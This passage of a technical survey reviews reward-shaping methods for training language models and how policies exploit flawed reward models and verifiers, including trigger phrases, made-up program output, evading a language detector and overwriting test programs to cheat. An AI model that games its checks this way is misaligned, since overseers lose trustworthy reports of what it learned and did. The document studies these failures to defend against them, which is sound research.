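reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt from the starting model.

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward-model training, so PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the new answer to the reference. With several references, PAR averages these probabilities. The default was ten references per prompt, but one worked about as well.

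At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so most rewards are near 0.5. The sigmoid is steepest there, with a slope of 0.25. At a score 4 points above the reference, the slope is only 0.018.

Centring the scores on a reference matters because, with uncentred scores, training may start on a flat part of the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues found that centred versions had consistently higher win rates than uncentred ones. They also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, which has a slope of about 0.0004 at the reference score. With this sigmoid, the policy learned slowly at first, and reward hacking followed.

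The paper also proves that PAR limits the variance of the return, the discounted sum of future rewards, to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With the paper's γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is far too loose to explain the results. Apart from the KL penalty, though, the policy receives only one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each answer, so the variance of that reward is at most 0.25, which is a more useful limit.

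### PAR against other methods

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. The table shows results after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared the answers with the starting model's for AlpacaEval and scored conversations from 0 to 10 for MT-Bench.

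| Method | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Answer length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Penalty on large scores in reward-model training | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| ODIN, which removes the effect of length | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped at one running deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
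| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM, average of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled with running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Five of the nine trained policies lost almost every comparison. ODIN's answers were the longest, even though its reward model is designed to ignore length. In a second pass through the data, the win rates of WARM and the minimum–maximum method fell, while PAR's stayed high.

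These results don't show how much of PAR's lead comes from bounding, because all methods used the same KL coefficient, 0.005, and PAR also shrinks the scores. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so PAR reduces every score difference to a quarter or less, which makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward. The minimum–maximum method also shrinks the scores if their range is greater than 1. The win rate also improved when Fu and colleagues kept the raw score and raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. A fairer test would tune the coefficient separately for each method.

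Levelling off also slows reward hacking without removing the incentive for it. With a KL coefficient of β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Under PAR, answers scoring 4 and 8 points above the reference earn rewards of 0.982 and 0.9997. At β = 0.005, the best policy would multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 34. The two-pass experiment ended long before reaching this optimum, and Fu and colleagues describe PAR as delaying reward hacking.

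The probabilities are also less accurate at the top of the range. They tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. PAR still raises the reward by 0.2 as the probability goes from 0.8 to 1, compared with 0.3 as it goes from 0.5 to 0.8.

Results on a second dataset, HH-RLHF, support the idea that a bounded reward mainly protects the critic. With PPO and raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero, while training with PAR remained stable. With A2C, another algorithm that uses a critic, Gemma2-2B ended at about 40% with raw scores and 74% with PAR. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. Llama3.1-8B fell from 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

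GPT-5-nano judged these answers. In a check of 200 comparisons from PAR's training runs, two of the paper's authors gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. PAR had little effect on the best checkpoint of each run, so its main benefit is that developers no longer have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had earlier derived a related function from an explicit goal. They call an answer good if it would be preferred to a chosen reference answer, and they want the policy to sample from the starting model's answers as if only good ones counted. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to

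π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)

where π₀ is the starting model. Training with a KL penalty of standard strength leads to π₀(y | x) · exp(reward). The two match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good:

reward = ln σ(r − r_ref)

This function is meant to avoid overrating answers that are already good enough. Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Training on raw scores would multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about 10, even though a reward model can hardly measure such a small difference reliably. Training on the log-sigmoid reward would multiply it by only 1.01.

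The function has a ceiling of zero but no floor, as the table shows.

| Score minus reference | −4 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred score | −4 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.00002 |
| PAR | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99998 |

A good answer that the reward model badly underrates therefore still gets a large penalty. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off before the policy has learned much, and if it is too high, the function is almost a straight line. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of the answers' scores. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

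They trained a small version of PaLM 2, Google's language model, at several strengths of the KL penalty. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one. Comparing policies at the same distance avoids the problem with using a single penalty strength. Policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on two shortcuts that earned high scores: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

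The log-sigmoid did much worse in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, where its AlpacaEval win rate was below the starting model's. This may be because it is steeper than PAR below the reference. If an average answer scores one point below the 85th percentile, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.73 there, about three times PAR's slope at its own starting point. The same KL coefficient would restrain the policy less.

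Adding log-sigmoid rewards also prevents an inflated score for one quality from making up for a poor score on another. Suppose answer A beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references with probability 0.90 each, while answer B has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed rewards favour A by a factor of 1.8, because 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 is 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two judgements are independent for any given answer.

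### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtract the baseline without applying a curve:

reward = r − average score of k answers from the starting model

Like any baseline, this addresses an error shared by all answers to a prompt. It does not limit an outlier, since a score of 12 minus a baseline of 1 is still 11.

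For a pass-or-fail judge, the subtraction removes the FPR term and leaves the factor J, just as subtracting the group's mean does. Shen and colleagues prove a related formula with the same factor and present it as protection against noise. But J also scales the original reward, so the subtraction only removes the constant.

The method was tested with PPO on Llama 7B. On harmlessness prompts, evaluators preferred its answers 32.4% of the time and ordinary PPO's 14.7% of the time, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 judged first, and people then judged the ties and inconsistent cases. On helpfulness prompts, using five baseline answers instead of one raised the lead over PPO from 2.9 to 18.5 percentage points, although another table in the paper gives 23.0 instead of 18.5. These evaluations used only about 100 prompts per task.

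Wang and colleagues found no benefit from subtracting a reference score alone. They trained their policies to convergence, and subtracting the same constant from the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the best policy under a KL penalty. Subtracting a reference score may still help in shorter runs, where the critic has not yet learned how scores differ between prompts. Shen and colleagues also rescaled their rewards, so the two experiments differ in more than training length.

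### Rewards that add up over steps

Even if a reward model scores each reasoning step between 0 and 1, a policy can exploit it by adding steps, because the policy receives the sum of the scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such a model's scores to a reward for correct final answers. The policy learned to write many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the word "ready" earned 0.12 as a step, so a hundred such steps would add 12 to the reward.

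They proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and sets anything above zero to zero:

reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0)

An extra step can then cost something but never earn anything. Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one. In a solution with K steps, it gives

- r_k − r_{k+1} for steps before the second-to-last
- r_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
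- 0 for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers

Suppose the steps of a four-step solution score 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. The policy then inserts two useless steps before the last one, and each scores 0.90.

| | Original solution | Sum | With two useless steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 | 3.35 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 5.15 |
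| Clip, η = 0.80 | 0, −0.10, 0, 0 | −0.10 | 0, −0.10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.10 |
| Delta | 0.20, −0.10, 0.80, 0 | 0.90 | 0.20, −0.10, −0.10, 0, 0.90, 0 | 0.90 |

Under Delta, every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is always the first step's score. Adding steps cannot increase it.

Delta can still give credit to a useless step. Gao and colleagues point out that, under Delta, the return from any step onwards is that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. The last step has no score of its own. If the policy is ready to answer but first writes a useless step that scores 0.90, the return from that step is 0.90 higher than the return from answering immediately. The total reward stays the same only because the preceding step's reward falls by 0.90. Applying Clip before Delta removes this difference if the useless step scores above the threshold, because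 its score then becomes zero.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token.

| Reward | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus raw step scores (after one epoch) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
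| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores improved the policy by only about one percentage point over learning from correct answers alone. Both methods also discard information. Clip treats all steps above the threshold as equal, so a high threshold penalises sound steps and a low one leaves faulty steps unpenalised.

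### Using several reward models

These score transformations preserve the ranking of answers to any one prompt, but they can change which policy has the higher average reward. Suppose one policy's answers always score 2, while another's score 12 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher raw average (2.4 against 2.0), but with PAR and a reference score of 1, the first averages 0.73 and the second 0.42. If the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one, as the model used by Fu and colleagues did in about 30% of test pairs, the bad answer still earns more after the transformation.

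Correcting the order requires more information. Training several reward models as an ensemble provides it, and the ensemble scores conservatively where the models disagree. Its score can be the lowest individual score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies both rules to five reward models.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
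| Good | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 8.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 8.0, 7.5, 7.8, 8.2, 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

The average ranks the second answer above the good one, and both conservative rules correct this. Neither rule helps with the third answer, because the models give it similar scores.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles on preference data in which they had flipped 25% of the labels. Such flips can cause an ensemble's members to share some errors, because the flips shrink every member's score gaps, and members trained on the same examples may memorise the same wrong labels. An ensemble can detect only errors that differ between its members. Fu and colleagues summarise this study and another by Eisenstein and colleagues as showing that ensembles reduce the damage from optimising a flawed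 score, but that correlated errors can persist.

WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one model, so scoring takes less compute than running all of them. The five models that Fu and colleagues averaged had different random seeds and learning rates, but the same base model and training data. If the models shared some errors, we would expect the decline seen during the second pass through the data, though averaging weights differs from taking the lowest score.

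Another option is to leave answers with unreliable rewards out of the update, as PF-PPO (2025) does. It is hard to identify these answers without also losing useful ones. For instance, a filter based on the finding that preference probabilities become unreliable above 0.8 would remove the best answers along with the overrated ones, and it would remove a growing share of each batch as the policy improved.

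### A stronger critic

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, leave the reward model as it is and change the critic. In PPO, the advantage of token t is

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where V(s_t) is the critic's estimate of the future reward at that point in the answer, and λ controls how quickly the weight of later terms falls. With the settings that Fu and colleagues used (γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95), the final reward has a direct weight of only about 0.5% for a token 100 positions earlier. The critic's estimates largely determine the advantages of early tokens, so a critic that has fitted noise in the rewards passes it on to them.

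VRPO makes it harder for the critic to fit such noise. It compresses the critic's representation of the text into a random code and penalises the code for carrying more information than it needs to predict the reward. It also trains the critic to predict the words of the answer through a frozen language-model layer, which is meant to make the critic rely on the content. The critic still learns from the same rewards, so it could learn an error that recurs throughout training.

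Zhu and colleagues tested VRPO on customer-service and other everyday conversations, using Qwen3-8B and a learned reward model. The score is the average of three completion rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Start | Step 50 | Step 100 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.9% | 83.6% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| PPO | 85.9% | 88.2% | 81.4% | 40.1% |
| PPO, with the changes applied to the reward model | 85.9% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 47.7% |
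| VRPO | 85.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 83.8% |

VRPO avoided the collapse, but it ended below its starting point, and ordinary PPO was just as good at step 50. Like PAR, VRPO mostly gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training.

The evidence from mathematics is weaker. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers chosen by majority vote, which are often wrong. In one experiment, they trained and tested on the same four sets of problems. Average accuracy was 39.5% with PPO and 42.4% with VRPO. VRPO with only the compressed code reached 38.5%, and with only the word-prediction training it reached 39.3%, so neither part alone beat PPO.

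In a second experiment, with separate training problems, VRPO averaged 25.1% over seven tests and Dr. GRPO averaged 23.7%. That lead comes entirely from the 2024 AIME competition, where VRPO scored 10 percentage points higher, a difference of three problems out of 30.

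## Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Bounded scores and a steadier critic limit how far one discriminator error can move the policy in a single update, but they don't stop the policy from triggering it again. Once the policy learns to trigger a false positive, the false-positive rate measured at the start of training no longer holds.

A rare error that the policy can learn to trigger can do more harm than a common random one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained the language model OLMo3-7B on arithmetic with a verifier that passed correct answers and any answer containing the words "reason step by". Those words appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, so the false positive rate began at no more than about 15%. After training, only 2% of the policy's answers were right. When the verifier instead passed half of all wrong answers at random,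 87.4% of the trained policy's answers were right.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the true reward. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward. Each of the 500 steps used 64 new problems, with four answers to each.

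The paper calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on anything else about the problem or the answer. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training with different verifier errors.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
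| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, so accuracy lagged behind clean training but ended at a similar level. "Delay" is a less accurate description of OLMo3-7B with 50% random false negatives, which was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

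With systematic false negatives, the policy can learn to avoid whatever the verifier rejects. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a class of problems, the policy cannot avoid the error and learns nothing from those problems.

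When answers close to the true value also passed, the false positive rate (FPR) rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then passed, so the advantages were zero and learning plateaued. The policy kept the arithmetic it had already learned, because getting close to the true value requires most of the same skill as getting it exactly right.

The two trigger words had different results because the policy answered differently with each. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. With "python", it wrote a program and made up the program's output, giving −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen policy trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of problems, close to the 91.0% after clean training, while the one trained on "python" solved 4.0%.

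Even the plateau at 64.3% overstates what the policy learned. The untrained Qwen model reached 53.3% when sampled less randomly. Much of the rise from 20.6% may therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters, but they depended on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did no harm. But accepting nearly correct answers, which only stalled the other two models, made this one collapse at every tolerance except the strictest, 0.01%.

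### Which triggers spread

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain trigger t

where A* is the advantage an answer would get from a perfect verifier. In the earlier group of eight with two right answers, a right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. A trigger found in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, and a trigger found only in wrong answers has −0.58.

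They then trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word trigger that initially appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. The table shows four of them.

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

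Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau. A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy repeated its instructions and never answered. A rarer trigger with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, leaving training almost unharmed.

Gupta and Joshi summarise this predictor as the conditional advantage times the starting frequency. The product reflects both factors, but it doesn't rank the outcomes. It is −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by", only a twofold difference, although accuracy is near-perfect in one case and almost zero in the other. The two factors are more informative separately, because the sign of the advantage indicates whether a trigger that spreads will cause a plateau or a collapse, and the frequency indicates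 whether a harmful trigger will spread at all.

A wrong answer with the trigger earns the same reward as a right answer, so training tends to favour whichever is already more common, just as it does when a problem has several right approaches.

The designer can compute the predictor only if they know the trigger and have the true rewards for a sample of answers. Each phrase had only one run, and every phrase appeared in at least 5% of answers at the start.

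A smaller set of false positives can also hurt the policy more than a larger set that contains it. When the verifier accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it, the starting FPR was lower than when it accepted both, but so was the final accuracy, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

### Unreliable triggers and a trusted judge

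Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers work only some of the time. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked half the time, the policy did not learn to use it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated from the true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right answer if the trigger always works, but only half as much on average if the trigger works half the time.

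Occasional access to a trusted judge has a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi report that when they used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, training was delayed instead of plateauing. To prevent collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger.

The average rewards fit this pattern. A wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.9 on average when every tenth step uses a perfect verifier, compared with 0.5 when every second step does. A plateau is easier to escape because, once the faulty verifier passes every answer, its steps produce no advantages and only the perfect steps determine the direction of learning. A harmless trigger such as "Certainly" can persist because a perfect verifier also passes right answers that contain it.

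### Triggers in real verifiers

Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judged answers to competition mathematics problems, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. Most of the false positives were empty answers, which the policies settled on within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge on strings known to fool it cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

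Some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. In another study, incomplete unit tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward, but accuracy on other problems did not change, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps. The policy probably could not distinguish incomplete tests from complete ones.

Training before reinforcement learning can make a trigger more common. In a third study, the policy could overwrite the program that tested its answers. Researchers first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which used this cheat. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true reward only levelled off.

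### Why the earlier corrections don't remove triggers

The policy collapsed in the arithmetic experiments even though the rewards were only 0 or 1, so bounding the reward is not enough to prevent a collapse. When a reward model's scores are unbounded, a bound such as PAR's can slow the policy's drift towards extreme answers, but it doesn't rank an overrated answer any lower. An ensemble can lower that answer's rank, but only if some of its members give low scores to answers that contain the trigger.

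Clipping low rewards does nothing about false positives, because they are errors in the upward direction. Ratio clipping only slows a trigger's spread.

Correcting for error rates fails even if the designer continually updates the rates. Suppose a trigger has spread until the FPR is 0.95, while the FNR is 0. The surrogate reward is then 1 for a pass and −19 for a failure. It averages zero over all wrong answers, as intended, but a wrong answer with the trigger still earns 1, the same as a right answer. The correction also widens the reward gap between an answer with the trigger and a rejected answer from 1 to 20. In an algorithm without group normalisation, it would therefore push the policy harder towards the trigger.

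### When accepted errors grow

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a condition under which accepted errors spread. The condition doesn't require a particular trigger. They divide answers into right answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer and that training follows the exact average gradient.

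Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which a change of parameters raises that probability fastest. The share q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. For example, learning to write programs that pass tests might increase the likelihood of programs that handle only the tested cases more than that of correct programs. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so it can reinforce itself as these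 errors become more common.

In the simplest policy, one parameter controls each group. The first term, leakage, is then −1 and the second is 2q, so accepted errors spread only if they already outnumber right answers. A neural network's parameters affect all three groups at once, which can change this threshold. If leakage were −0.2 and the second term still 2q, accepted errors would spread from any share above 10%. If leakage were positive, they would spread from any share.

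A growing share of errors doesn't always mean falling accuracy. Suppose the verifier accepts 40 of 100 answers and a quarter of those are wrong, which leaves 30 right answers. If acceptance rises to 60 and the share of errors to 40%, there are 36 right answers. If the share rises to 60%, there are only 24, even though the average reward has gone up. In general, accuracy falls when

p · (growth of q) > (1 − q) · (growth of p)

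Moya and colleagues found both outcomes in a small simulated decision problem. When 10% of accepted choices were wrong at the start, accuracy improved along with the reward. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout. The condition applies only to the current policy, because the gradients change during training.

### What verifier feedback cannot reveal

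Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only verifier feedback is guaranteed to detect accepted errors in the training data. Their proof compares situations that produce identical training records.

Suppose programs A and B both pass every test, but one of them fails on untested inputs. The verifier returns the same verdicts whichever program is wrong, so with the same random choices, the policy samples the same programs and makes the same updates. A monitor with access only to this record must give the same labels whether A or B is the wrong one, so it mislabels at least one program in at least one of the two cases. It also can't be guaranteed to detect that an error exists, because the record would be the same if both programs were right.

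The same argument shows that no remedy is guaranteed to work. An update that makes B less likely without making A less likely would do what the designer wants in the first situation, but in the second it would suppress right answers and preserve errors. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help.

These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible pattern of correctness. A person who reads the answer "Thought Process:" can rule out many patterns because they know it solves nothing. Some detection methods use such knowledge. Gupta and Joshi's method uses pairs of contrasting sentences to find the direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes shortcuts, then lowers the advantage of answers that score high along that direction. In a coding task where the policy could overwrite its evaluator, this reduced the cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, although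 accuracy rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used a mirror-image argument to prove a no-free-lunch theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. If baking cakes also produces the maximum, the robot observes the same rewards whether the cake reward is real and the shower reward false, or the other way round.

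Over 100 steps, a robot that bakes for k steps and showers for the rest earns a true reward of k in the first case and 100 − k in the second. The best possible total is 100 in each case, so the robot loses 100 − k in the first and k in the second, and at least one of these losses is 50 or more. The general theorem is that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest worst-case loss of any policy.

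Avoiding this problem requires further assumptions or information. Everitt and colleagues consider environments where the designer has made some situations safe from reward corruption and can limit how many others are corrupt. Even then, an agent that reasons about the possible corruption can do almost as badly as the worst policy. Richer feedback can help, for example when the agent learns the value of a situation from a source outside that situation.

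Choosing randomly among options that appear good can also help if corrupt ones are rare. If 100 plans appear excellent and 5 of them exploit a fault, a random choice will exploit the fault 5% of the time. An agent that always takes the highest observed reward might exploit it every time.

### Correcting with audited answers

Moya and colleagues obtain the missing information from audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really right. Let h be the gradient of the probability of audited errors, and g the gradient of the verifier's reward. Their correction adds

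u = −λ[ h − (h · g / ‖g‖²) g ]

to the usual update g. The first part moves the policy away from the audited errors. The second removes any immediate effect on the acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so if total acceptance is unaffected, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to right answers.

If the audits cover all accepted errors, the total probability of those errors falls when λ times the squared length of the bracketed vector exceeds h · g, which measures how strongly the ordinary update promotes them. The designer can instead audit, for example, a random quarter of accepted answers and count each error found four times, which keeps the estimate of h right on average but makes it noisier.

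In the main test, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected.

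After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when auditing covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it covered a quarter of them.

The result from auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is more useful than the result from auditing all of them. This verifier never rejects a right answer, so auditing every accepted answer gives the true reward, and a designer could train on the audit labels instead. The task was also favourable because the policy began with plenty of right answers to reinforce and there were enough accepted errors for audits to find them at once. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 used a trigger, auditing 64 answers per step would find one about every 16 steps. Moya and colleagues leave training with limited and imperfect audits to future work.

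### Overoptimisation curves

The same problem had appeared earlier in preference reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by this "gold" model, then trained a policy against a proxy. As the proxy's score rose, the gold score first rose and then fell.

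Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and is back at its starting level when d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. In terms of the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the distance of the peak.

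They also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), and a fit to results for n up to 1,000 correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

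Label noise did not cause the decline, because the gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as the better one. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's scores wouldn't explain the decline either. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus such noise, with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy's score would on average be a gain in the gold score, so the gold score would keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that another kind of error is involved. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger would be consistent with the decline.

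Later work found the same curve without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train directly on preferences, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. The fitting error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats the turning point as a function of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so a KL limit that suits one dataset may not suit a larger one.

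### Is a penalty for leaving the starting policy enough?

These curves suggest that keeping the policy close to its starting point would be a simple defence. The KL penalty is meant to do this, and in Fu and colleagues' experiments a stronger penalty improved the final win rate. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

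Moya and colleagues prove that the penalty limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but does not determine whether it rises or falls. For a pass-or-fail reward, this is because the best policy under the penalty makes every accepted answer to a prompt more probable, relative to the rejected answers, by the same factor, exp(1/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. The ratio of errors to right answers among the accepted answers therefore does not change.

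The penalty does protect the policy on prompts it can already solve. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 32 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of 100. With β at 0.1, nearly all of the best policy's answers are ones the verifier accepts, and 84% of those are right. But on a harder prompt, 1 answer in 100 might be right while 10 are wrong and contain a trigger. The best policy then gives a wrong answer 91% of the time. The penalty also pulls back a policy that has learned to prefer right answers more strongly than the starting policy did.

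A stronger penalty reduces the errors, but the policy also learns less. Limiting wrong answers with the trigger to 20% on the harder prompt requires a β of about 1.2. At that strength, the best policy gets only 49% of answers right on the easier prompt, instead of 84%. These figures treat each prompt separately, but in a real network, a trigger learned on hard prompts can spread to easy ones because the same parameters produce the answers to both.

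## Whether a more accurate discriminator gives a better policy

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Ranking accuracy only roughly predicts how good the trained policy will be. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But one checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one added only 0.8 points to the policy's score, and a checklist judge trained better policies than reward models that scored higher on RewardBench.

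Ranking accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. It also counts every misranked pair equally, regardless of how often the policy produces those answers.

### Accurate but slow

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores by reward variance, the variance of the scores it gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt.

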